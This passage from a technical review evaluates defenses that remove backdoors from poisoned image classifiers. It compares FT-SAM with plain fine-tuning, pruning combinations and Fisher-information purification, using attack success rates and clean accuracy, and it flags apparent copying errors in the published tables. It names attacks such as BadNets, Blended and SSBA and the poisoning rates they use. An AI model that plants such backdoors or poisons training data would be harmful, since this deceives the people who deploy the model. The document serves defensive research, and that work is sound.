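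This is an inference, since Zhu and colleagues do not report accuracy for each class. Their results with the second network, VGG19-BN, are consistent with it. The CLA and SIG models start at about 83.4% on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, and plain fine-tuning cuts their ASRs to 8.42% and 2.90%.

However, plain fine-tuning does not always remove a backdoor, even when the model has a lot left to learn. A VGG19-BN model trained on Tiny ImageNet with an all-to-one BadNets backdoor gained 6.3 points of accuracy during plain fine-tuning, but its ASR fell only from 99.96% to 99.45%. In the clean-label models, it may matter that the mistakes concern the target class itself.

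The 5% results are more useful to a defender because a careful attacker would not poison a whole class. The resulting model would misclassify every ordinary image of that class and fail a simple accuracy check. Plain fine-tuning looks good against clean-label attacks only when the attacker does poison the whole class.

Wu and colleagues found a similar dependence on the poisoning rate over a wider range, from 0.1% to 10%. As the rate increased, the ASR after plain fine-tuning first rose and then dropped sharply. More poisoned data strengthens the backdoor up to a point. Beyond that, it also damages the model's ordinary performance, and fine-tuning weakens the backdoor as it repairs this damage.

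At the lower poisoning rates, FT-SAM's radius was not fixed at 2, and there is no published rule for choosing it. If the choice depended on the measured ASR, the results at those rates would be somewhat optimistic.

#### Poisoning 1% of the data

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, FT-SAM left an average ASR of 3.21% and an average accuracy of 92.64%. The highest ASR was 8.23%, for Trojan. The average DER was only 85.8%, mostly because the backdoors were weaker. Their average ASR before fine-tuning was 75.59%, so even a perfect defense would have scored 87.8%.

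There is no usable figure for plain fine-tuning at 1% poisoning, because in the appendix to their preprint Zhu and colleagues print the same accuracy and ASR as at 5% for all ten attacks. As a result, fine-tuning appears to raise the ASR of the Blended backdoor from 73.88% to 83.63% and that of the LF backdoor from 85.94% to 96.23%. The repetition is easy to miss because the DER values differ between the two tables, as they use the correct starting points for each rate.

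In the 5% column, Blended and SSBA both have an ASR of exactly 83.63%, which may be another error or a coincidence.

Results for a related method, neural attention distillation (NAD), give some idea of how plain fine-tuning would have done at 1% poisoning. NAD fine-tunes one copy of the model on clean data and uses it as a teacher while fine-tuning another copy. Zhu and colleagues describe its results as very similar to plain fine-tuning's. At 1% poisoning, NAD left attack success rates of 47.94% for Blended, 87.73% for CLA and 99.87% for Trojan, and the average across all attacks was 54.59%. Plain fine-tuning probably also left many of these backdoors in place.

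### Other datasets and a second network

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, and with VGG19-BN on all three datasets. The poisoning rate was 10% and the clean set 5%. The CIFAR-10 averages cover ten attacks, while the Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB averages cover eight, leaving out SIG and CLA.

| Dataset | Network | ASR before | ASR, plain | ASR, FT-SAM | Accuracy before | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, FT-SAM |
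|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 95.71 | 38.81 | 2.47 | 91.24 | 91.83 | 92.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19-BN | 87.42 | 16.35 | 2.83 | 87.90 | 89.60 | 89.22 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PreAct-ResNet18 | 89.64 | 41.76 | 1.16 | 56.35 | 55.75 | 52.18 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG19-BN | 81.65 | 52.19 | 1.49 | 50.98 | 51.64 | 50.68 |
| GTSRB | PreAct-ResNet18 | 97.71 | 62.43 | 0.57 | 97.35 | 98.09 | 97.02 |
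| GTSRB | VGG19-BN | 83.63 | 45.95 | 0.48 | 97.01 | 96.96 | 96.78 |

The most consistent result in these experiments is that FT-SAM leaves a lower attack success rate (ASR) than plain fine-tuning. Its highest ASR in the six settings was 7.50%, for CLA on VGG19-BN. After plain fine-tuning, Blended and SSBA still had ASRs between 56% and 99% in all six.

Plain fine-tuning was less predictable against other attacks, such as BadNets. It removed both the all-to-one and all-to-all BadNets backdoors on CIFAR-10, but on GTSRB it left attack success rates of 45.77% and 42.01% with PreAct-ResNet18. With VGG19-BN on GTSRB, it left 30.37% for the all-to-one backdoor and 88.12% for the all-to-all one. These GTSRB models already classify about 97% of ordinary images correctly, and fine-tuning them takes only about 400 updates, so the weights may hardly have moved.

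The low-frequency (LF) attack hardly worked on VGG19-BN even before any defense, with an ASR of 13.83% on CIFAR-10, 7.73% on Tiny ImageNet and 0.42% on GTSRB. These results lower the VGG19-BN averages for both methods but don't show how well either one removes a backdoor. All the useful evidence on LF comes from PreAct-ResNet18, where ASR on every dataset was at least 83% after plain fine-tuning and less than 4% after FT-SAM.

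The GTSRB average for plain fine-tuning on VGG19-BN also appears to include a copying error. For the input-aware attack, Zhu and colleagues give an accuracy of 91.34% and an ASR of 19.54%, the same figures as for CIFAR-10. That accuracy is low for GTSRB, where every other plainly fine-tuned VGG19-BN model scores above 97%. Without that row, the average ASR is 49.7% instead of 45.95%.

#### The accuracy cost on Tiny ImageNet

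On Tiny ImageNet with PreAct-ResNet18, FT-SAM lowers average accuracy from 56.35% to 52.18%, while plain fine-tuning lowers it only to 55.75%. FT-SAM's drop is about 7% of the original accuracy, though Zhu and colleagues call it "only a slight drop".

For three of the eight attacks, the extra loss bought nothing:

| Attack | ASR, plain | ASR, FT-SAM | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
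| BadNets, all-to-one | 0.44 | 0.21 | 55.56 | 51.91 |
| Input-aware | 0.68 | 1.01 | 57.86 | 52.69 |
| WaNet | 0.18 | 0.79 | 57.37 | 54.32 |

A defender does not know which attack a model contains, so they cannot choose plain fine-tuning for these three attacks and FT-SAM for the rest. Plain fine-tuning left attack success rates between 87% and 94% against Blended, LF and SSBA. Most defenders would probably accept FT-SAM's loss of accuracy to avoid that risk.

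The drop in accuracy may come partly from the small amount of clean data per class. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a clean set of 5,000 images contains about 25 per class, compared with 250 on CIFAR-10. The radius was also larger, 8 instead of 2. With VGG19-BN and a radius of 6, FT-SAM lost only 0.3 points on the same dataset, though those models were less accurate to begin with. Zhu and colleagues tested different radii only on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how much accuracy a smaller radius would have preserved on Tiny ImageNet.

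Some classes can also lose much more accuracy than the average shows. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) compared accuracy on each class before and after purification with several methods, but not FT-SAM. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, plain fine-tuning of a BadNets model lowered overall accuracy by 0.58 points, but the worst-affected class lost 13.67 points. With another method, an input-aware model gained 0.72 points overall while its worst-affected class lost about 25. Only overall figures are available for FT-SAM, and its average loss of four points over 200 classes could include very large losses in some of them.

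### How much clean data the methods need

Zhu and colleagues also varied the size of the clean set on CIFAR-10, keeping the poisoning rate at 10% and ρ at 2. The table gives averages over their ten attacks. The update counts are based on an assumed 100 epochs throughout.

| Clean data | Images | Updates, approx. | Accuracy, plain | ASR, plain | Accuracy, FT-SAM | ASR, FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
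| 10% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 92.24 | 33.26 | 92.46 | 2.29 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 1,000 | 91.83 | 38.81 | 92.10 | 2.47 |
| 1% | 500 | 200 | 91.12 | 48.30 | 90.38 | 2.18 |

FT-SAM removed the backdoors about as well with 500 clean images as with 5,000, but with 500 it lost about two points of accuracy and was slightly less accurate than plain fine-tuning. The Trojan model's accuracy, for example, dropped from 93.47% before purification to 90.63%.

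More clean data helped plain fine-tuning against some attacks. When the clean data increased from 1% to 10%, ASR fell from 69.51% to 10.44% for the input-aware attack and from 94.87% to 65.32% for SSBA, but only from 87.98% to 77.20% for Blended. A larger clean set also means more updates in the same number of epochs, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra images from that of the extra training.

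FT-SAM computes two gradients per update and plain fine-tuning computes one, but this extra computation alone is unlikely to explain FT-SAM's lower ASR. Plain fine-tuning with 10% clean data makes about 2,000 updates, and FT-SAM with 5% clean data makes about 1,000, so the amount of computation is about equal. Plain fine-tuning still leaves an average ASR of 33.26%, against 2.47% for FT-SAM, even though it has twice as many images.

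Step size is harder to rule out as an explanation for FT-SAM's advantage, because FT-SAM moves the weights further than plain fine-tuning does at the same learning rate. A higher learning rate might have let plain fine-tuning remove more backdoors, probably with some loss of accuracy, as happened with Blended in the curvature experiments by Karim and colleagues. A fair test would tune plain fine-tuning's learning rate as carefully as FT-SAM's radius, then compare the ASRs at equal clean accuracy.

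#### Variation between runs

Plain fine-tuning can be unstable, as its Trojan results show. The ASR was 99.70% with 1% clean data, 35.50% with 5% and 99.61% with 10%. There is no obvious reason why 2,500 clean images would weaken a backdoor that survives both 500 and 5,000. The 35.50% may be a lucky run or an error, and the corresponding ASR at 5% poisoning was 99.87%. If the Trojan ASR in the main experiment had also been 99.6%, plain fine-tuning's average there would have been 45.2% instead of 38.81%. With FT-SAM, the Trojan ASR was between 2.50% and 4.36% for all three clean sets.

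Song and colleagues found variation between runs for WaNet as well. They ran plain fine-tuning three times on the same CIFAR-10 model, with clean data equal to 5% of the training set, and checked the model at several stages of each run. The ASR fell to 10% or lower at one of these stages in two runs, but never in the third. The 1.26% that Zhu and colleagues report for WaNet may therefore be less typical than it looks.

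Another run could easily reverse small differences, such as 1.70% against 1.63% for all-to-one BadNets. This uncertainty matters little for LF or SSBA, where the two methods differ by almost 90 points.

### Using FT-SAM after pruning

Many pruning defenses end with ordinary fine-tuning to recover lost accuracy. Zhu and colleagues replaced that last step with FT-SAM in two of them, fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), and tested both against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. For ANP, they kept the set of disabled neurons fixed and then fine-tuned the model. The ASRs below are in percent, with the two fine-tuning methods alone for comparison.

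| Attack | Plain alone | FT-SAM alone | Fine-pruning, plain | Fine-pruning, FT-SAM | ANP, no fine-tuning | ANP, plain | ANP, FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 1.70 | 1.63 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 3.83 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| Blended | 82.22 | 4.91 | 8.32 | 5.42 | 57.38 | 42.28 | 2.57 |
| LF | 93.89 | 3.81 | 21.32 | 17.42 | 26.38 | 63.33 | 4.00 |
| Input-aware | 65.85 | 1.07 | 10.95 | 1.14 | 11.10 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
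| SSBA | 90.04 | 2.80 | 20.27 | 14.73 | 16.18 | 35.46 | 4.16 |
| WaNet | 1.26 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 1.54 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| SIG | 5.74 | 0.80 | 7.06 | 5.06 | 97.24 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CLA | 10.76 | 3.52 | 78.72 | 33.76 | 0.18 | 6.44 | 2.09 |
| Average | 43.93 | 2.44 | 18.52 | 9.84 | 26.73 | 18.85 | 1.99 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that FT-SAM improves both pruning defenses, which is true compared with plain fine-tuning after the same pruning. For fine-pruning, however, FT-SAM works better without the pruning step. With FT-SAM alone, an average of 2.44% of triggered images still reach the target class, against 9.84% when pruning comes first. Pruning first leaves more of the backdoor for LF, SSBA, SIG and especially CLA, where a third of triggered images still reach the target class.

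Pruning, not FT-SAM, seems to cause the damage in the CLA model, because plain fine-tuning also does much worse there after pruning, leaving an ASR of 78.72% instead of 10.76%. Yet the same pruning makes plain fine-tuning far more effective against Blended, LF and SSBA. Pruning alone left an average ASR of 96.6% and lowered accuracy by about ten points, so fine-tuning then has a lot to repair, which may explain why it removes more of those backdoors. The paper doesn't explain the opposite effect on CLA. The CLA backdoor may share neurons with ordinary recognition. Pruning would then keep those neurons and remove the inactive ones, which the model might otherwise have used to relearn the target class.

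ANP combines better with FT-SAM. The combination's average ASR of 1.99% is slightly below that of FT-SAM alone, but its average accuracy is also lower, at 91.4% instead of 92.0%. Reducing ASR by less than half a point is a small benefit for adding a second defense with its own threshold to set. Plain fine-tuning after ANP sometimes raised the ASR, from 26.38% to 63.33% for LF and from 16.18% to 35.46% for SSBA, while FT-SAM lowered it in both cases.

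### Misaligned baselines

The DER scores that Zhu and colleagues give for different clean-set sizes and for the pruning combinations contain an error. From SIG onward, the starting values sit under the wrong attacks:

| Attack | Starting accuracy / ASR, main experiment | Starting accuracy / ASR, clean-data experiment |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | 84.49 / 97.87 | 92.65 / 95.89 |
| SSBA | 92.88 / 97.07 | 84.49 / 97.87 |
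| Trojan | 93.47 / 99.99 | 92.88 / 97.07 |
| WaNet | 92.80 / 98.90 | 93.47 / 99.99 |

An extra pair of values under SIG shifts the correct pairs for SIG, SSBA and Trojan one place along. The results after purification with 5% clean data are identical to those in the main experiment, so the models are the same. The table of pruning combinations leaves out Trojan but has the same wrong starting values for SIG, SSBA and WaNet.

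The error changes the DER because that score depends on the starting values. For SIG with 5% clean data, FT-SAM's DER is 96.80% in the clean-data experiment and 98.53% in the main one, although accuracy and ASR after purification are the same. With the wrong baseline, a gain in accuracy of almost seven points appears as a loss of 1.5. The distortion is larger for pruning without fine-tuning, where the printed DER for SIG is 50.12% but the correct starting values give 55.2%.

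The preprint's appendix shows the same fault in the experiment with a direct penalty on the weights, for SSBA and Trojan but not for Blended or LF. In all these tables, the accuracy and ASR after purification are safer to use than the DER because they do not depend on the baselines.

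## Penalising curvature directly: Fisher-information methods compared with FT-SAM

FT-SAM looks for flat minima without computing curvature. Karim and colleagues argued that backdoored models sit in sharp minima, then built two rival methods around the Fisher information matrix, a stand-in for the Hessian. Natural-gradient fine-tuning (2023) uses this matrix to choose the size and direction of each step. Fisher Information guided Purification, or FIP (2024), adds the trace of the matrix to the loss.

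### Natural-gradient fine-tuning

Suppose a model gives the correct label y of an image x the probability p(y|x). Let g be the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights. The Fisher matrix is the average of g times its own transpose over the clean images:

F = average of g·gᵀ

The i-th diagonal entry is the average of gᵢ². A large entry means that a small change in weight i strongly affects the model's predictions on clean images.

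The 2023 method freezes every layer except the last and updates that layer's weights θ by

θ ← θ − α·F⁻¹·∇L_p(θ)

where α is the learning rate. For example, suppose two weights both have a gradient of 0.1, and F has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An ordinary step moves both weights equally. A natural-gradient step moves the second weight a hundred times as far as the first, because changing it hardly affects clean predictions. FT-SAM, by contrast, gives larger perturbations to weights that are large.

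The loss L_p is the usual cross-entropy plus a term that holds important weights near their starting values θ̄:

L_p(θ) = L(θ) + (η/2)·Σ F̄ᵢᵢ·(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

Here F̄ is the Fisher matrix at the start of fine-tuning. Dropping this term lowered average accuracy over seven attacks by about 0.7 points.

Natural-gradient steps can stay large when ordinary gradients vanish. In the earlier one-weight model, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), the ordinary gradient has size 1 − p and F is (1 − p)². The natural-gradient step divides the gradient by F, so its size is 1/(1 − p), which grows from about 8 at w = 2 to about 3,000 at w = 8. The method may therefore remove backdoors simply because it moves the weights much further than ordinary steps do.

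Longer training gives this explanation some support. When Karim and colleagues trained the last layer in the ordinary way for 2,500 epochs instead of 100, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 7.13% for Blended and 0.26% for SIG, but stayed at 82.34% for BadNets and 86.18% for Trojan.

The update rule also does not specify how to approximate F⁻¹, which a working version must do. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 model has 5,120 weights, but a Fisher matrix averaged over 500 images has a rank of at most 500, so it has no inverse. On ImageNet, a dataset of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the last layer has about two million weights, so the full matrix would have about four trillion entries.

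The 2023 paper also compares ordinary SAM with the other optimizers. The table gives average ASR and clean accuracy, in percent, over seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Layers trained | ASR | Clean accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | None | 99.0 | 91.5 | – |
| Ordinary steps | All | 7.0 | 85.3 | 78.1 |
| SAM | All | 5.9 | 85.7 | 116.3 |
| Natural gradient | Last | 4.5 | 87.6 | 38.3 |
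| Natural gradient | All | 3.7 | 88.0 | 173.2 |

SAM lowered ASR by only one percentage point more than ordinary fine-tuning, mainly because ordinary fine-tuning already worked well on these models. When Karim and colleagues trained only the last layer, SAM failed almost completely, leaving an average ASR of about 90% across six attacks. SAM evidently has to change earlier layers to work, while natural-gradient steps can block the backdoor at the classifier.

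### From the largest eigenvalue to the Fisher trace

For FIP, Karim and colleagues wanted to minimize the loss plus λmax, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H. Computing H at every step would be too expensive, so they replaced λmax in two stages:

λmax(H) ≤ Tr(H) ≈ Tr(F)

The inequality holds if the other eigenvalues sum to zero or more. This is guaranteed at a minimum, where no eigenvalue is negative, but not elsewhere. For instance, if the eigenvalues are 5 and −4, λmax is 5 but the trace is 1. Fine-tuning moves the model away from its starting minimum, so the inequality can fail during training.

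The approximation Tr(H) ≈ Tr(F) is reliable when the probabilities that the model assigns match how often each label occurs. But F uses only the correct labels, so it can badly underestimate the curvature of a confident model. In the one-weight example, the curvature is p(1 − p) but F is (1 − p)². At w = 2, the curvature is 0.105 and F is 0.014. At w = 8, the curvature is about 3,000 times as large as F. The trace of F is therefore not an upper bound on λmax, and a model can lower it just by becoming more confident.

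The trace of g·gᵀ is the squared length of g, so

Tr(F) = average of ‖g‖²

FIP therefore penalizes the squared gradients of individual images. SAM is similar, since to first order it adds ρ times the length of the batch's average gradient to the loss. The two differ when the images' gradients cancel. In the earlier example with gradients of +1 and −1, SAM's penalty would be zero but Tr(F) is 1.

The complete FIP loss is

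L(θ) + η_F·Tr(F) + (η_r/2)·Σ F̄ᵢᵢ·(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

The last term is the same kind of restraint as in the 2023 method, but it extends beyond the last layer. On CIFAR-10, η_F is 0.001 and η_r is 5. The gradient of the trace takes a lot of computation, so FIP calculates it only once every ten updates.

### The fast version

Most of the published FIP results come from a faster version, which adjusts far fewer numbers. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a layer's weight matrix W as

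W = U·Σ·Vᵀ

The matrices U and V describe a set of input and output patterns, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ give the strength of each pattern. Fast FIP keeps U and V fixed and changes only the singular values, setting to zero any that would become negative.

Karim and colleagues give the example of a convolutional layer with 128 input channels, 256 output channels and 5×5 filters, which has 256 × 128 × 5 × 5 = 819,200 weights. Written as a matrix with 256 rows and 3,200 columns, these weights have only 256 singular values. Fast FIP tunes the singular values instead of the weights, so it tunes 3,200 times fewer numbers.

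Because of this restriction, fast FIP can weaken or turn off a pattern that responds to the trigger, but it can't learn a new one. Even so, it removed backdoors slightly better than full FIP. On the eight attacks where both were tested, fast FIP had an average ASR of 1.5% and clean accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 1.8% and 89.1% for full FIP.

### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Karim and colleagues tested FIP and FT-SAM against 14 attacks on PreAct-ResNet18. FT-SAM reduced the ASR by an average of 94.29 points and FIP by 95.86. The methods differed more in clean accuracy, which fell by an average of 4.53 points with FT-SAM and 2.28 with FIP. The table gives results for seven of the attacks, in percent.

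| Attack | ASR, FT-SAM | ASR, FIP | Accuracy before | Accuracy, FT-SAM | Accuracy, FIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.74 | 1.86 | 92.96 | 86.17 | 89.32 |
| Blended | 2.13 | 0.38 | 94.11 | 88.93 | 92.17 |
| Input-aware | 3.35 | 1.17 | 92.52 | 88.41 | 90.97 |
| SSBA | 3.68 | 4.24 | 92.80 | 88.51 | 90.18 |
| WaNet | 2.96 | 2.38 | 92.29 | 87.45 | 89.67 |
| SIG | 0.73 | 0.92 | 88.64 | 83.38 | 86.73 |
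| CLA | 1.89 | 2.04 | 92.78 | 87.18 | 91.37 |

FT-SAM left a slightly lower ASR than FIP for SSBA and both clean-label attacks, SIG and CLA. However, another table in the same paper gives FIP an ASR of 0.12% for SIG and 1.04% for CLA, which would put FIP ahead on both.

Both methods did worst against the composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of features from ordinary classes instead of an added pattern. The attack success rate was still 18.81% after FT-SAM and 14.60% after FIP. Such a trigger is probably hard to remove because the model needs the same features to recognize clean images.

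The results were similar on ImageNet, with 11 attacks on a ResNet50. FT-SAM reduced average ASR by 94.80 points and accuracy by 4.24 points, while FIP reduced them by 95.44 and 2.40 points.

Karim and colleagues also measured how often a purified model classified triggered images correctly, which they call the label correction rate. Averaged over 12 attacks, it was 76.0% after plain fine-tuning, 78.2% after FT-SAM and 79.4% after FIP. Against SIG, FT-SAM cut the ASR to 0.73%, but the trigger still caused many errors, as the model correctly classified only 57.64% of triggered images compared with 83.38% of ordinary ones.

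### Repeated figures

Some of the 2024 paper's figures for FT-SAM may not come from FT-SAM. The 2023 paper did not test FT-SAM, but it tested adversarial weight masking (AWM), a defense that searches for trigger-like changes to the input and masks the weights that respond to them. For all eight GTSRB attacks that appear in both papers, the 2024 ASR and accuracy for FT-SAM are identical to the 2023 values for AWM.

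On CIFAR-10, nine of the 13 shared accuracies and six of the ASRs match in the same way. On ImageNet, many of the decimals match even where the whole numbers differ. For BadNets, for example, Karim and colleagues reported an ASR of 21.18% for AWM in 2023 and 1.18% for FT-SAM in 2024.

FIP's results also overlap with older ones. On CIFAR-10, its ASR is the same as that of last-layer natural-gradient fine-tuning for nine of the 13 attacks tested in both papers, and, as noted earlier, the curvature values match too. A mislabeled column could explain the GTSRB figures, but neither paper explains any of the overlaps.

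The head-to-head results are therefore weak evidence about which method is better. The 2023 comparison of SAM with ordinary and natural-gradient steps is somewhat better evidence, because its SAM figures differ from those in the later FT-SAM column. But it covers only ordinary SAM, with an unknown perturbation radius ρ.

### Why FT-SAM loses more accuracy here

If the FT-SAM figures are genuine, they still need explaining, because FT-SAM lowered accuracy much less in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. In that paper, average accuracy fell by only 0.5 points across the eight CIFAR-10 attacks that use wrong labels.

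One reason is that Zhu and colleagues used 2,500 clean images in their main experiment, while Karim and colleagues used 500. The description of the baseline is ambiguous about the number of images, but a separate test with varying amounts of data confirms that it was 500, because FT-SAM's ASR and accuracy on BadNets at that size exactly match those in the main comparison.

The smaller clean set explains only part of the gap. When Zhu and colleagues cut their own clean set to 500 images, the average loss on those eight attacks rose to 2.1 points, still less than half of 4.53.

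Differences in settings may explain some of the rest. Karim and colleagues ran a general-purpose implementation of SAM for 100 epochs, but they do not report ρ or whether they used the adaptive matrix. Zhu and colleagues found that leaving out the matrix lowered average accuracy by about one point. Karim and colleagues also used batches of 128 images instead of 256, so the same number of epochs gave about twice as many updates on the small clean set.

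A more basic reason may be that any fine-tuning reduced these models' accuracy. Karim and colleagues report plain fine-tuning on seven of the attacks, where it lowered average accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 4.8 for FT-SAM. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from how they fine-tuned the models, not from the search for flatness. In their 2023 experiment, SAM even gave slightly higher accuracy than plain fine-tuning.

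As in the 2023 experiment, plain fine-tuning also removed most of these backdoors. It left an ASR of 4.81% for Blended, whereas Zhu and colleagues found 87.98% with the same number of clean images. Karim and colleagues also used a stronger Blended trigger, with a blend ratio of 0.2 instead of 0.1. Whatever the cause, models on which plain fine-tuning already works are a poor test of what FT-SAM adds.

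Another concern is that the developers of FIP ran the FT-SAM baseline themselves and may have tuned it less than their own method. They chose two penalty strengths for FIP and lowered its learning rate tenfold after 40 of its 50 epochs. For FT-SAM, they list no learning-rate decay and no search over ρ. They suggest that SAM may do worse because it searches a region of fixed size, but FIP's penalty strengths are also fixed in advance.

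### Very little clean data and heavy poisoning

The largest accuracy gaps appear in harder conditions. In one test, the defender has only ten clean images, one per CIFAR-10 class. In another, the attacker has poisoned half the training data. All values except the number of images are percentages, and the ASR was 100% before purification in every case.

| Test | ASR, FT-SAM | ASR, FIP | Accuracy before | Accuracy, FT-SAM | Accuracy, FIP |
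|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 10 clean images | 10.46 | 7.38 | 92.96 | 74.10 | 83.82 |
| BadNets, 50 clean images | 8.51 | 5.91 | 92.96 | 83.63 | 86.82 |
| BadNets, 50% poisoning | 5.52 | 4.53 | 85.11 | 69.81 | 82.32 |
| Blended, 50% poisoning | 2.97 | 2.21 | 83.28 | 65.70 | 76.37 |
| Trojan, 50% poisoning | 5.59 | 4.66 | 85.97 | 72.98 | 81.30 |

With ten clean images, FT-SAM removed most of the BadNets backdoor but lost almost 19 points of accuracy, while FIP lost nine. A term that holds important weights in place should help most when the clean set is too small to relearn what fine-tuning damages, so it is plausible that FIP loses less accuracy here. But BadNets is among the easier attacks to remove, and the outcome could depend heavily on which ten images the defender has.

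These tables also contain repeated figures. The FT-SAM result for 50 images equals the 2023 result for AWM. In the poisoning test, FT-SAM's accuracy on BadNets and its ASR on Trojan both equal the 2023 figures for plain fine-tuning at all three poisoning rates tested.

### Other kinds of model

Karim and colleagues also compared the methods outside ordinary image classification. On a classifier of three-dimensional shapes, FT-SAM left a lower ASR than FIP for two of four attacks and a higher one for the other two. FIP kept accuracy 1.5 to 2.0 points higher than FT-SAM. In machine translation, both methods nearly eliminated the attacker's chosen output, and FIP scored slightly better on ordinary text.

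For images that can have several labels, the results again suggest a small benefit from SAM. Plain fine-tuning left ASRs of 19.3%, 18.5% and 17.2% on three datasets, while FT-SAM left 17.9%, 15.2% and 14.3%. FIP did better than FT-SAM on two of the datasets and worse on the third.

### Running time

On CIFAR-10, purification took an average of 98.1 seconds with FT-SAM and 20.8 seconds with fast FIP on the same type of graphics card. Karim and colleagues attribute FT-SAM's longer time to SAM's two gradient computations per update. Fast FIP's time excludes the initial decomposition of the weights, which takes another 3.63 seconds.

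Most of the speed comes from tuning only the singular values. Full FIP took 91.7 seconds to run 50 epochs, almost as long as FT-SAM took to run 100.

A defender could also run FT-SAM for less time. When Zhu and colleagues tracked removal epoch by epoch, the ASR fell to 5.0% after about 70 updates. With 500 images in batches of 128, 70 updates would take about 18 epochs, or 18 seconds at the speed measured here. A shorter run might leave a higher ASR on harder backdoors, but the fivefold difference in time depends largely on when each method stops.

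### Removing the flatness penalty

FIP adds two terms to the ordinary loss, and Karim and colleagues removed each in turn. The table gives averages, in percent, over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, along with FT-SAM's results on the same attacks.

| Method | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 99.7 | 91.9 |
| Fast FIP | 1.5 | 89.6 |
| Fast FIP without the trace penalty | 4.6 | 90.0 |
| Fast FIP without the term that holds weights in place | 1.4 | 86.9 |
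| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.1 |

Without the trace penalty, its only explicit push towards flatness, fast FIP still achieved about 97% of its reduction in ASR. Adding the penalty lowered the ASR for all eight attacks, including from 5.54% to 1.86% for BadNets, but reduced accuracy by about 0.4 points.

This does not rule out flatness as the cause, because fine-tuning can flatten a model even without a curvature penalty. Karim and colleagues do not report λmax for the version without the penalty, so it is unclear how much flatter the penalty made the models. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) also presents FIP as a defense that works by reaching flatter minima. However, it describes poisoning as preparing a "wide basin", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that poisoned models start in sharp minima. The paper offers this account as a prediction to be tested.

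FIP's advantage in accuracy comes from the term that holds important weights in place. Without it, FIP's average accuracy drops by 2.7 points, to about the same level as FT-SAM's. The term has nothing to do with flatness, and a defender could add it to FT-SAM. Comparing FIP with that version of FT-SAM would be a fairer test of the two ways of seeking flat minima.

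## How the results hold up in evaluations by other groups

Most of the results so far come from the groups that developed FT-SAM or its rival FIP. Other groups have also found that FT-SAM removes standard backdoors on CIFAR-10 with little loss of accuracy. Their results on GTSRB are less favorable, and few of their tests include plain fine-tuning under the same conditions.

### The 2025 review

The largest independent evaluation of backdoor defenses does not cover FT-SAM. Abad and colleagues drew their 183 papers mainly from nine security and AI conferences, and ICCV, the computer-vision conference that published FT-SAM, is not one of them. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments, but none tested plain fine-tuning. The closest methods they ran are NAD and i-BAU, two of the defenses that Zhu and colleagues compared with FT-SAM.

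The review is still useful because it shows how much a defense's ranking can change between datasets. Abad and colleagues tested on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Metasift, a data-filtering method, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to about 12%, too low for a model to be useful. On ImageNet, Metasift was the only defense that worked, with about 71% accuracy and an ASR below 1%. NAD was among the best methods on CIFAR-100 but greatly reduced accuracy on ImageNet with every network.

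Whether NAD or i-BAU performs better also depends on the dataset. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Zhu and colleagues, i-BAU removed far more of the backdoors than NAD. On CIFAR-100, the two left similar attack success rates, mostly between 20% and 33%, but i-BAU kept only about 39% accuracy, while NAD kept more than 60%. Ranking first on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a defense will do well on harder datasets, yet 73% of the surveyed defenses rely on CIFAR-10 or MNIST.

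Some of these failures may come from poor settings. Abad and colleagues ran every defense with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. When they repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them.

### Losses that average accuracy can hide

Clean accuracy measures how many test images a model classifies correctly, not which ones. Suppose a model classifies 9,300 of 10,000 images correctly. If purification makes it misclassify 200 of those and corrects 150 others, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, even though 2% of the test images are newly misclassified.

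Song and colleagues studied this problem at the level of classes. If class c makes up a share w_c of the test images and its accuracy changes by R_c, then

change in overall accuracy = Σ w_c·R_c

A large loss in one class can barely change overall accuracy. With 100 classes of equal size, a 50-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by half a point, and gains in other classes can cancel that. In one CIFAR-100 test against BadNets, adversarial neuron pruning lowered overall accuracy by 1.9 points and accuracy on the attacker's target class by 52.

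Song and colleagues did not test FT-SAM, but their six methods include plain fine-tuning. They ran each method three times, using clean data equal to 5% of the training set. From the saved versions of the model in each run, they took the most accurate one with an ASR of 10% or less. The table gives the results for plain fine-tuning. Changes and losses are in percentage points, averaged over the runs that met the ASR limit.

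| Dataset | Attack | Runs that reached the limit | ASR (%) | Change in overall accuracy | Loss in worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 3 of 3 | 3.00 | −0.56 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 2 of 3 | 9.83 | +0.93 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 3 of 3 | 1.81 | −0.58 | 13.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 3 of 3 | 8.99 | +1.98 | 9.00 |
| GTSRB | BadNets | 3 of 3 | 1.92 | +0.47 | 7.52 |
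| GTSRB | WaNet | 1 of 3 | 2.96 | +0.87 | 6.00 |

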